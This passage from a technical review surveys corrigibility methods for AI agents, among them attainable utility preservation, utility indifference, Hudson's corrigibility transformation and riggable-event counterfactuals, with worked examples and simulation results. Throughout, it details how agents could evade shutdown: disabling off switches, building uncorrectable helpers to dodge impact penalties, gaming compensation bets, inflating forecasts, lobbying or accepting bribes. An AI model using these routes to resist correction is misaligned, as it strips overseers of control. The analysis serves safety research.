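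Rollouts also require a model of what the world does when the agent is idle. That is less than a full model of the environment, but it has to include what people will do, since they press the switch.

### Krakovna's trade-off

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna described a problem that rollouts do not solve. An agent is driving to a destination along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout from the moment of acceleration ends with the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, even if it later stops at the light.

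Suppose the destination is worth 10 and the pedestrian's death carries a penalty of 4. The agent receives this penalty when it accelerates. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty and the agent ends with 6. Braking changes the default outcome, which adds another penalty of 4 and leaves the agent with 2. Penalizing only losses would remove the penalty for braking, but the agent would still have no reason to brake, and stopping takes time. Under the inaction baseline, the reference is a world where the car never left and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent does better by stopping.

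Braking at the light is a form of offsetting, because it undoes an effect of the agent's own acceleration. A baseline that restarts at every step removes the incentive to offset, so it also removes the incentive to cancel harm that is already on its way. The same problem arises with off switches. Suppose an agent sets a timer that will disable its switch tomorrow. Rollouts include this delayed effect, so the agent is penalized when it sets the timer. From then on, the baseline is a future in which the switch is disabled. Cancelling the timer is the right thing to do, but it would lower the agent's attainable utility, so a penalty based on absolute differences would penalize the agent a second time.

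Krakovna preferred the inaction baseline with a repaired task reward, as described earlier. Where the designer can't change the reward and the agent seldom earns any, she suggested restarting that baseline only when the agent earns reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the reference restarts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. If the agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shop, it hasn't earned any reward yet, so the door is still closed in the reference and the agent has a reason to close it. This compromise works less well for a switch. If the agent disables the switch, finishes the task and collects its reward, the reference restarts with the switch disabled, and the agent no longer has a reason to repair it.

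### Paying to be less able

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact and indifference papers described earlier, raised the more basic objection that AUP depends on what the agent could do, which an agent can change without changing anything it will do.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that is penalized whenever it could reach a red button in fewer than seven turns. The robot has no interest in the button, but its work takes it nearby. If it could alter itself at a small loss so that the button was always at least seven turns away, it would. This makes its preferences inconsistent over time, since it would accept a loss now to take options away from its later self. People do this too, usually to keep themselves from giving in to a temptation they expect, but the robot gives up an option it would never have used.

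The examples in that essay use the starting state and inaction as baselines, but *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the inconsistency to the distance measure, rather than to those baselines or to restarting the baseline every turn. Each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will follow the best possible policy for some goal, so any limit on its choices alters the penalty. A penalty that doesn't optimize over the agent's own policies is more or less consistent.

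One technical reply is that the designer can record the robot's self-imposed limits as part of the state of the world. The penalized reward is then an ordinary function of states and actions, and an agent that maximizes it is consistent in the usual sense. But the robot still scores higher with the limits than without them, even if it walks the same route, so it still has the incentive Armstrong worried about.

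### Building a helper

A robot that only hobbles itself may do little harm. The problem is worse if it can first build an agent that isn't hobbled. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, also by Armstrong, describes a robot that earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight turns away, so the attainable utility for that goal is γ⁸. The parts for a second robot are nearby.

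Assembling the parts doesn't move the builder closer to the red button or further from it, so it carries no penalty. The builder programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the builder wants. The two idle turns avoid a penalty because the Q-value is calculated as if the builder sets off for the red button immediately, and a helper that is standing still can't block the builder or speed it up. After switching the helper on, the builder does nothing forever. The builder's action now matches the reference at every step, so its penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The helper could then break the builder's off switch, and it needn't have an off switch of its own.

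Inaction rollouts make this harder. The builder stays idle in reality as well as in the rollout, so the helper has no signal for when it is safe to misbehave. Once the helper exists, the penalty works much like one with an inaction baseline. That baseline also leaves a gap. In one version of the grid, where only gains in ability count, the builder must take a winding route of 28 turns to avoid coming within eight turns of the red button. A helper can walk straight past the red button and reach the blue one in nine turns, because the penalty formula counts only what the builder could do. Building the helper is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

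Also penalizing losses of ability constrains the builder more, but Armstrong thinks a clever builder could get around this. He compares the builder to someone who must keep a small, constant amount of cash in their pocket. They can spend or drop cash, and carry a bank card so they could always get more. The builder's equivalent of the card is a helper that would obey certain orders, slowly, if the builder gave them.

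Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty is an obvious fix, but it requires a definition of a helper, and Armstrong doubts there is a good one. The builder could get some jobs done by setting a boulder rolling, but a boulder doesn't choose its path, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve by choosing another.

Turner replied by changing the auxiliary goals. In this version, the only auxiliary goal is the agent's own task, and the penalty applies only when the agent becomes better able to achieve it. If the agent builds a helper to hold this ability level constant, the helper must also stop the agent from getting better at its task, which seems to defeat the purpose of building it. The penalty still discourages the agent from disabling the off switch, since escaping shutdown makes it better able to do its task. In the off-switch grid, the agent with this penalty disabled the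 switch only when β was 0.125 or lower, compared with 1 or lower for the original learner. But this version gives up much of what made AUP attractive, because an agent that smashes a vase without getting better at its task receives no penalty. Critics objected that a measure with no protection against side effects lacks something essential.

It doesn't fully close the loophole either. Armstrong answered with a helper whose program depends on when the builder finishes it. If the builder finishes on time, the helper holds the builder back for one turn, then starts the task. If the builder pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts at once. Either way the task is done at the same time, so at each step of construction, building and doing nothing have the same value and the penalty is zero. Turner accepted that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP, but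 thought a better design might still remove the incentive. The objection has little force for an agent that cannot build or reprogram anything, but current software agents routinely write code and start other agents, so they always have the necessary parts.

### Two uses from 2025

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the stepwise baseline and random auxiliary goals from AUP and adds concern for another person. Its grids are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vat next to it, and some vats have a person trapped inside.

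In a grid where a vat blocked the shortest route, about 4 percent of vats survived when the agent had only the task reward, and 99.5 percent survived when the penalty was added. When the vat held a person, the agent without the penalty rescued them 98.7 percent of the time, but only because it was taking the shortcut. The penalty cut rescues to 0.3 percent, because doing nothing leaves the person in the vat and the reference therefore gives the agent no reason to help.

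Tong and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison from the other person's position. They use the agent's own Q-values to estimate how much better or worse off it would be, in that person's place, if it acted rather than did nothing, and they reward it for improvements. The rescue rate rose to 99.8 percent, and the agent still left the vats alone when nobody was trapped. But their side-effect penalty counts only losses, and none of the grids has an off switch. The losses-only agent in *Conservative Agency* disabled its switch, and nothing in this agent's design suggests it would behave differently.

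Nayebi's framework is aimed squarely at the off switch. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing the task. The impact part is based on AUP, but the comparison is different. If b is the agent's belief about the state of the world before it acts and b′ its belief afterwards, then

U₄ = −(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

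where u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1. Nayebi defines inaction here as an imaginary move that leaves the world exactly as it is. The reference is thus the present moment held still, whereas Turner and colleagues use whatever the next step would bring if the agent were idle. Changes that people make during the step can then count against the agent. One of the suggested utilities, whether the switch works, need not change when somebody uses the switch. Another, preserving the power supply, could make a shutdown look like an impact.

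The formula also scores states directly, with no assumption that the agent will pursue each goal as well as it can. According to Armstrong's diagnosis, this should remove most of the inconsistency over time. However, U₄ no longer measures how much the agent could do unless the designer includes a utility for it.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or turn the agent off. If the weights are far enough apart and the task utility never exceeds a known bound B, every optimal policy waits for the person, leaves the switch usable and tells the truth. This result depends little on the reference policy, because the deference term is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, and its weight is large enough to outweigh the other terms.

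A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to imperfectly learned scores, but its assumptions are very restrictive as written. They require a safety margin for each of three parts of the score. The margin for the impact part is smaller than its weight α₄, and it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. Four of the weights are at least as large as α₄, so the sum is more than 4α₄. That is possible only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. An agent like that barely cares about anything beyond the next step. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor

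1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for a task of T rounds. With γ below 1/9 and ten rounds, this factor is above 387 million, so the learned scores would have to be almost perfect for the bound to say anything.

Nayebi requires every helper that the original agent launches to inherit the same five parts. This works if launching an agent is a distinct action that the designer can control. It doesn't cover a helper that the agent assembles by other means. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after someone has tampered with it.

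## The agent's own uninterrupted behaviour as the reference

If the reference is a world in which the agent does nothing, the agent is penalized for most of what it does, including its task. Utility indifference instead uses a reference in which the agent continues its task without interruption. When people do interrupt the agent, it gets the utility it would have received otherwise, so the interruption doesn't leave it worse off.

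*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose motives people don't fully understand. Someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it has no motive to do this. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people, which can otherwise gain by manipulating the learning process.

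### The corrective reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the payment a corrective reward. If R is the old reward and R′ the new one, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

at the moment of correction. V*(R) is the most it could still have expected to earn under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it now expects to earn under the new one.

In the switch example, suppose the new reward gives 3 for a proper shutdown. An agent that would have gone on to earn 10 receives C = 10 − 3 = 7 when people press the switch, then earns 3 by shutting down.

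V(leave) = ½ × 10 + ½ × (7 + 3) = 10

V(disable) = 10 − 1 = 9

The agent leaves the switch alone. It doesn't press the switch itself either, because that also lowers its total reward by 1, to 9. For a task worth 100, the totals are 100 and 99. Unlike a fixed compensation, C stays correct when the stakes change, because the agent calculates it at the moment of the press. Once the agent has received C, it can earn only the new reward, so it has a reason to stop.

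The agent prefers leaving the switch alone by exactly the amount that tampering would reduce its payoff. If disabling the switch takes no effort, both options are worth 10 and the agent is indifferent. If disabling it saves effort worth 1, perhaps because the switch is in the way, disabling is worth 11 and the agent does it, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent's reward changes after a known step t, its policy is optimal for the old reward up to t and for the new reward after t. The proof is that, before the change, the agent expects V(R′) from the new reward and V*(R) − V(R′) from the correction, which add up to V*(R).

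In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses 1 unit of reward for asking for identification, and 1 if a random human check finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximizes total reward gives everyone a wristband, which is worth 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance. With a corrective reward between the two jobs, extra wristbands no longer increase its total, so it judges guests by appearance at the door. It still serves anyone with a wristband at the bar.

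### When the forecast begins

Soares and colleagues had examined a slightly different compensating term, equal to the old reward the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button minus the new reward it would expect if somebody did. Both forecasts are made before the press, and this difference in timing gives the agent an incentive to gamble.

Suppose the agent can finish its task for a guaranteed reward of 10, or take a bet that gives 12 with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise nothing. Nobody else will press the switch, but the agent builds a small arm that presses it if the bet fails. The switch now stays unpressed only when the agent wins, so the agent's expected reward given no press is 12. If it loses, the arm presses the switch and the agent receives that 12 as compensation. The agent therefore gets 12 whether it wins or loses, although the bet would average only 3.6 without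 the arm.

The corrective reward avoids this because its forecast begins at the press. By then the agent has lost the bet and could earn nothing more under the old reward, so it receives no compensation for the loss. The bet is worth 3.6 again, and the agent turns it down.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced the problem in a simulator. The agent using the 2015 formula took the bet at every winning probability tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent whose forecast began at the press took it only when the odds were even or better. This second agent ignored the arm, so it still caused its own button to be pressed whenever it took the bet and lost. The 2015 formula also breaks down when the agent is certain that people will press the button, because it then has to average over cases with zero probability.

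Starting at the button press also has a drawback. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a system that, on shutdown, receives the reward it expected when it reached the state where the button is. Such a system may still avoid that state, or turn itself into an agent with no button, because another route may offer more reward than it could expect from there. Carey suggests giving the system the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown, but this is close to the 2015 formula and seems open to the same kind of bet.

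### A simulated car factory

Most of Holtman's tests take place in a simulated car factory, run for 25 steps by an agent that can predict everything in its world. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of step 6.

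Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman could stop this by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman then added a correction function, the difference between the two forecasts, calculated at the moment of the press. The agent stopped lobbying, even when one lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

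Holtman also tested whether the agent would tamper with the button directly. At step 3 the agent could press or disable the button, which multiplied that step's production by a factor Holtman chose. At 0.99 the agent left the button alone, at 1.00 it was indifferent, and at 1.01 it either pressed or disabled the button. These are the three cases from the switch example, and a 1% change in one step's production is enough to move the agent from one to another.

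The designer therefore has to ensure that tampering leaves the agent worse off in practice. Holtman suggests that a control centre keep sending the agent cryptographically signed permission to continue, so that people can "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. The designer can also penalize the agent if anything enters a safety zone around its hardware, although the agent may find loopholes in the definition of the zone. Neither measure depends on how much the task is worth, but the designer must be sure that tampering never saves the agent anything.

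### Planning for a press that never comes

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent with utility indifference as acting as if a shutdown instruction could not occur. This is nearly right, but Holtman warns that it isn't exact, because the factory agent knows when people will press the button and uses that knowledge in some unusual cases.

One consequence is waste. At step 6 the agent could stop production to upgrade its petrol line from 10 cars per step to 20. It did so, although people pressed the button immediately afterward and it never used the upgrade. The compensation covered all the petrol cars that the upgraded line would have built, which made up for the production lost during the upgrade.

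The agent also neglects things that matter only after the press. In another test, a fault would stop electric production at step 10 unless the agent repaired it at step 3, which meant building one fewer car. The uncorrected agent made the repair because it expected to need electric cars later, but the agent with the correction skipped it. After the press, it built electric cars for three steps and then could build nothing.

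Holtman fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent, if corrected now, would be unable to score at least 5 under its new reward. The agent then prevented the fault. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no new reason to lobby. Holtman also adds a sixth condition to the five from 2015, that the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down properly. But the designer has to decide in advance how well an agent must be able to carry out a shutdown.

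### Bribes and sabotage

The correction protects the agent's reward from lobbying, but someone can still bribe the agent to remove the correction. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered extra petrol cars if the agent deleted its correction function. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, then went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. With an even higher penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protection from giant meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter its reward could extort cars from it.

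A subtler problem is that the agent may be able to increase its corrective reward by lowering V(R′), the forecast of its shutdown reward, which is subtracted. The subtraction is harmless as long as the agent later receives the amount subtracted. But suppose it can lower the forecast from 3 to 1 without changing what it will actually receive. Its compensation then rises from 7 to 9, and it still receives 3 by shutting down, so the total reward for being corrected rises from 10 to 12.

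Holtman found that the factory agent could do this by building a device that reads its reward function and slows down electric production if the agent is running only the post-press reward. V(R′) is forecast for exactly such an agent, so the predicted reward falls. The real agent runs the full combined reward, so the device never slows anything down. The agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra reward sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

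The LessWrong wiki's article *Utility indifference* records a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein against a version with a negated reward term, and the advice to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Holtman's repair keeps the negative sign but changes the forecasts so that the imagined agent contains the same physical reward function as the real one, and no device can distinguish the two. Holtman proves that the repaired agent acts on the old reward before the press and on the new one after it. The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that preserves its reward function, but the Cat's offer can make this assumption false.

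### Interruptions during learning

The factory agent knows everything from the start, but an agent that is still learning has another problem, because interruptions change the experience it learns from. If people often stop a robot near a doorway, it may learn that doorways are worth little and avoid them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary, forced change to the agent's policy. The reward stays the same, and the aim is for the agent to learn what it would have learned without interruptions.

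Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Suppose the agent's next action would normally be worth 10, but half the time people force it to do something worth 0. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. It learns a value of about 5 for reaching this position, so interruptions make the position look worse. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whatever the agent does, so it learns a value of 10.

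Q-learning therefore needs no corrective reward. For Sarsa, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the correction as

C = αγ · [ Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is the learning rate, a is the action the agent would have taken in the next state s′, and a′ is the one people made it take. With this term, Sarsa learns as if nobody had interrupted.

The result holds only if there are some limits on how often people interrupt, and if interruptions change the agent's actions but not the world. If an interruption leaves the agent in a state where no action achieves anything, even the best action there has no value, so Q-learning will learn to avoid interruptions. Hudson similarly objects that the method works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals, which excludes any agent that knows it has an off switch.

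### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation of October 2025 is meant for an agent that knows about its switch. It builds a corrigible version of almost any goal, using an unusual reference in which the agent takes the same action but refuses to be corrected.

First, the designer gives the agent a real ability to reject updates, such as a shutdown or a new goal, without penalty. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept an update that arrives during that step. Here a₀ means taking action a and rejecting updates, and a₁ means taking the same action and accepting them.

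The designer then replaces the reward with a forecast. Let Q(s, a₀) be how well the original goal would do if the agent took action a, rejected any update, and kept pursuing that goal afterward. The new reward is

R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

where δ is a small bonus for accepting. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent cares only about its reward for the current step. It can still act sensibly over the long run because the forecast already includes the long-term consequences.

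In the switch example, with δ set to 1, the four options have these values:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, reject | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the switch, reject | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent would leave the switch alone and reject the press. It has no reason to disable the switch when it can reject the press without penalty. The transformed goal keeps that ranking of actions but makes accepting better than rejecting. The agent receives δ for being willing to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so it gains nothing by causing a press. Any positive δ will do, since the bonus is the same for both actions.

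Hudson's main theorem has two parts. The first is that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if, in any set of states, its goal were guaranteed to survive instead of being updated through proper channels. The designer decides which channels are proper, and the agent may resist updates through any others. This part requires a "basic" goal, one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has.

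The second part is that, until the first proper signal arrives, an agent with the transformed goal achieves the original goal as well as an agent pursuing it directly. This requires the world to respond in the same way whatever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that the goal stays unchanged. Hudson expects violations of this condition in practice to favour the transformed goal, because people are more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

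This definition of corrigibility only rules out disabling the switch in order to avoid updates. The agent may still disable it for other reasons. If the agent loses nothing by disabling the switch, the second and fourth rows of the table are both worth 11. If disabling it saves effort worth 1, the fourth row is worth 12 and the agent disables the switch. Hudson acknowledges the case where the agent loses nothing, and says that designers must ensure it loses something by disrupting the signals.

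The agent must also really be able to reject updates, or it has no experience to check its forecasts against. Most of this experience is easy to get, because accepting and rejecting lead to the same outcome when no signal arrives. But a well-trained agent stops rejecting updates. Hudson suggests making it reject a small share of them anyway, which means the off switch would sometimes fail by design. An operator could press it again, but that may be too late in an emergency.

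### Two gridworld tests

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grids. In the first, the agent received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, and its path crossed two tiles that each had a 90 percent chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one of the signals was proper, and each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the improper tile and accept the proper signal.

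In the second, the agent received a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered a proper update that switched the agent to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to ignore the supervision while picking and accept the update when it came.

Hudson compared five kinds of agent over 64 training runs in the first grid and 32 in the second. The table gives percentages. The first two columns are from the shutdown grid with both tiles working, and the last two are from fruit grids where 60 or 20 percent of the tiles held fruit.

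| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled proper tile | Accepted update, 60% fruit | Accepted update, 20% fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Small reward for being updated | 6.3 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Large reward for being updated | 9.4 | 10.9 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Unable to reject | 0.0 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 64.5 |
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 3.1 | 97.7 | 95.0 |

With the transformed goal, the agent accepted nearly every proper shutdown signal, which the proper tile sent 90 percent of the time. In the remaining runs the agent reached the goal, so the improper tile never stopped it. When the proper tile was switched off from the start, the agent reached the goal in every run.

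The agents that couldn't reject updates had to obey every signal they received, so they learned to avoid receiving any. In the first grid, most of them disabled the proper tile. In the grid with the most fruit, they picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit on average, while the standard agent picked 7.82.

The comparison with the large reward is less convincing. In the first grid, this agent received 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, yet it accepted less than 10 percent of the time. An agent that had learned to maximize this reward would have accepted far more often. Before the main training, Hudson had trained all the agents on episodes in which they always rejected shutdown. The agent therefore probably hadn't learned the best policy, and its low acceptance rate is weak evidence of what the large reward encourages. Hudson notes that the agent never learned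 to step back onto the shutdown tile until a signal came, though doing so would have earned it more.

### Questions about training

A reader of the proposal asked Hudson how it would work outside small grids. Current language models learn by adjusting the probabilities of their actions and don't look up the best action in a table of Q-values. Hudson replied that the model can estimate the values of a sample of possible actions, average those values weighted by probability, and make the actions with above-average values more likely.

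The reader also pointed out that the forecasts describe the original, incorrigible goal, so someone would first have to train an agent on that goal for many steps, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson answered that pretraining already gives a model a lot of information about the world, so it would need much less of this training, and that the difficulty applies to training any very capable AI.

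The proposal also assumes a decision theory in which an agent considers only what its actions cause, but a language model might reason differently. Hudson expects training to discourage other kinds of reasoning and suggests training against them explicitly, but doubts that this would be robust.

Finally, the reader argued that trained agents don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. Hudson agreed, but replied that an agent that isn't pursuing anything has less reason to resist correction, and that the transformed reward still reinforces accepting updates at every step. This is a reasonable answer for agents without strong goals, but it is less reassuring for an agent that has learned some other goal and pursues it competently, because the theorem doesn't cover that goal.

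### Inflated forecasts

Rewarding an agent according to its own forecast gives it a reason to inflate the forecast. In the switch example, an agent with a corrective reward might convince itself that the finished task would have been worth 1,000. If people then press the switch, it receives compensation for 1,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the agent has a true model of the world, but an agent that can alter its own beliefs might not keep its model true.

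Hudson deals with this by giving the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. Any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to affect that reward, and with a discount factor of zero the agent doesn't care about later rewards. A further theorem extends this to agents that have learned a slightly wrong reward, such as one that gives different values to states where the agent has a different goal. The theorem still assumes a discount factor of zero. An agent that had learned to care about future rewards would again have a reason to inflate its forecasts.

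The part of the system that makes the forecasts can also have the wrong incentives. It predicts the results of several actions, but the agent takes only one, so nobody checks the other predictions. The forecaster could steer the agent toward actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two forecasters compete, so that one gains only what the other loses and neither has an incentive to favour a particular action.

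### Repairs and successors

Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* includes the requirement that the AI should want to preserve its switch, even if it can modify itself. Indifference doesn't provide this. Suppose a storm breaks the switch, and repairing it reduces the agent's utility by 1. A compensated agent gets 10 by leaving it broken and 9 by repairing it. Hudson's agent gets 10 + δ and 9 + δ, so both agents leave it broken.

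Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues made the problem look worse than it is by treating the reward function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it. If the function is stored in the agent's own hardware, the agent has a reason to protect it. Holtman proves that the agent also has a reason to protect the part that applies after a press, as long as a press has some chance of happening. This helps if the check for a press is part of the same program, as with the signed messages, but not if it is a separate switch on the wall.

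Armstrong and O'Rourke raise the related worry that, under their own scheme, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), which gives the agent a small stake in what happens after correction. But if the new reward is positive, this also gives the agent a small reason to seek correction.

Holtman found a similar trade-off with helpers. The factory agent could build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent, with or without a stop function, at the same price. With the full correction, it was indifferent between the two. When Holtman multiplied the correction by 0.9, the agent cared enough about the future to choose the line with the stop function, but it also started lobbying a little. The penalty for being unable to shut down properly made the agent choose that line without lobbying. But the penalty would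 not cover a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the new reward counts finished cars.

Hudson extends the transformation to helpers by letting an agent reject updates to every agent it creates, and to every agent that those create. The agent then gains nothing by building a helper that people can't correct. Incorrigible helpers may still be easier to build, so Hudson adds a penalty larger than any advantage they could offer. To apply it, the designer must know exactly which actions create such helpers. Hudson points out that the larger their advantage, the more effort the agent will put into building something similar that technically avoids the penalty. Armstrong's doubts about defining a helper apply here too.

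### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Until somebody intervenes, these agents pursue the original goal as well as they can, so any flaw in the goal is also in the reference. Suppose the quickest way to finish the task poisons a river, and the task reward doesn't account for rivers. An agent compared with an idle world could lose points for the poisoning, but one compared with its own uninterrupted behaviour loses nothing, since it would have poisoned the river anyway. Hudson accepts that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone updates it, and suggests further work on conservative methods such as attainable utility preservation.

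As Holtman stresses, indifference has an advantage here because the agent doesn't care how long people take to discover a flaw, debate it and press the button, so it has no reason to delay them for the sake of its old goal. But it has no reason to help them either, so if it knows about the river and telling people would take any effort, it stays silent. It may also have other reasons to influence people, who can get in its way without pressing any button, for example by refusing to sell it materials. Holtman mentions later work on an agent that provably meets all six conditions and still lobbies for reasons unrelated to the button.

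*Human Control* adds two requirements that address part of this. The agent should keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown whenever it would be beneficial, and people should be able to shut it down without causing harm. Hudson's transformation covers neither, but Hudson says designers can build both into the goal before transforming it. They would then have to specify correctly what people need to know and what counts as harm, even though the off switch is there to correct mistakes in that same goal.

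## A fixed default policy that decides which reward applies

A corrective reward compensates the agent after people change its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a method that needs no compensation, in which a fixed default policy determines which of two rewards the agent gets.

### Riggable events

An event X has an indicator, I_X, which gives each complete history of actions and observations a number from 0 to 1. This number is the probability that X happened. Partway through, the agent can only form an expectation of the number, and the expectation may depend on what it plans to do next. X is unriggable if, after every partial history h, any two policies π and π′ lead to the same expectation:

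I_X(h, π) = I_X(h, π′)

An event is unriggable if no action by the agent would, on average, raise or lower its estimate of the event's probability. A coin toss in another room is unriggable. The agent may look at the coin, which moves its estimate of heads from ½ to 0 or 1, but those two results still average ½. Events that don't meet this condition, such as a press of the off switch, are riggable.

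*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong when a reward depends on a riggable event. A child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The mother will answer banker, which gives a reward of 10, and the father will answer doctor, which gives a reward of 1. Suppose asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal the child adopts. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the rewards.

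### What would have happened under the default

Armstrong and O'Rourke replace a riggable event X with Y, the event that X would have happened under the default policy π₀, and call this the policy counterfactual. For each situation s in which the world might have started, they work out how probable X would be under π₀. They then weight the results by how probable each starting situation is, given everything the agent has done and seen:

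I_Y(h) = Σₛ P(s₀ = s | h) · P(X | s₀ = s, π₀)

As in the first section, the score is I_Y · R₀ + (1 − I_Y) · R₁, where R₀ is the reward for a world with X.

The agent can't rig Y because it can't influence either factor in the sum. The default policy fixes one factor, and the other concerns the past, which the agent can learn about but can't change. By Bayes' rule, the average of the agent's possible later estimates equals its present estimate.

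Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the designer should calculate Y within the agent's model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Otherwise the agent might expect its actions to shift the result, although they can't in the designer's own model.

### The wristband robot

The concert robot from the previous section gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. A default changes this behavior. In the model, half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance matches their age two thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 when it checks a guest's ID, but checking always leads to the right decision. If it doesn't check, there is a 1 percent chance that a human will, and the robot loses 1 if the human has to correct a mistake. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for selling a drink to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for selling to a guest without one.

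If the robot gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it with probability 1/200. Otherwise it sells a drink. Its average is

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

If it sorts guests honestly by appearance, half of them end up with wristbands, and a human catches a mistake with probability 1/300. Its average is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300

Armstrong and O'Rourke's default is to check every guest's ID. Under that default, a guest gets a wristband exactly when they are an adult, so I_Y equals p, the robot's current probability that the guest is an adult. Serving the guest is now worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, whether or not they have a wristband. Giving a likely minor a wristband no longer adds any reward at the bar and still risks a penalty at the door. Giving everyone a wristband and a drink now averages 0, while sorting by appearance averages 1/6, so the robot sorts by appearance.

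The default would be a bad policy to follow. It loses 1 per guest at the door and gains nothing on average at the bar, where checking ID means serving at random, so its average total is −1 per guest. This doesn't matter, because the robot only has to work out what would have happened under the default.

However, about a third of the guests the robot serves are minors who look like adults. It could avoid this by checking IDs, but each check loses it a full point, and knowing a guest's age gains it only about a third of a point at the bar.

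### Other defaults for the same robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke test only one default, but others are easy to try in their model. If q is the probability that the guest would have a wristband under the default, serving is worth 2q − 1, so the robot serves whenever q is above ½.

| Default at the door | Adult would have a wristband | Minor would have a wristband | q | Guests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
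| Always check ID | 1 | 0 | p | Those who are probably adults |
| Never give a wristband | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01p | Nobody |
| Always give a wristband | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 + 0.01p | Everybody |
| Choose among the three at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 + 0.34p | Those who are probably adults |

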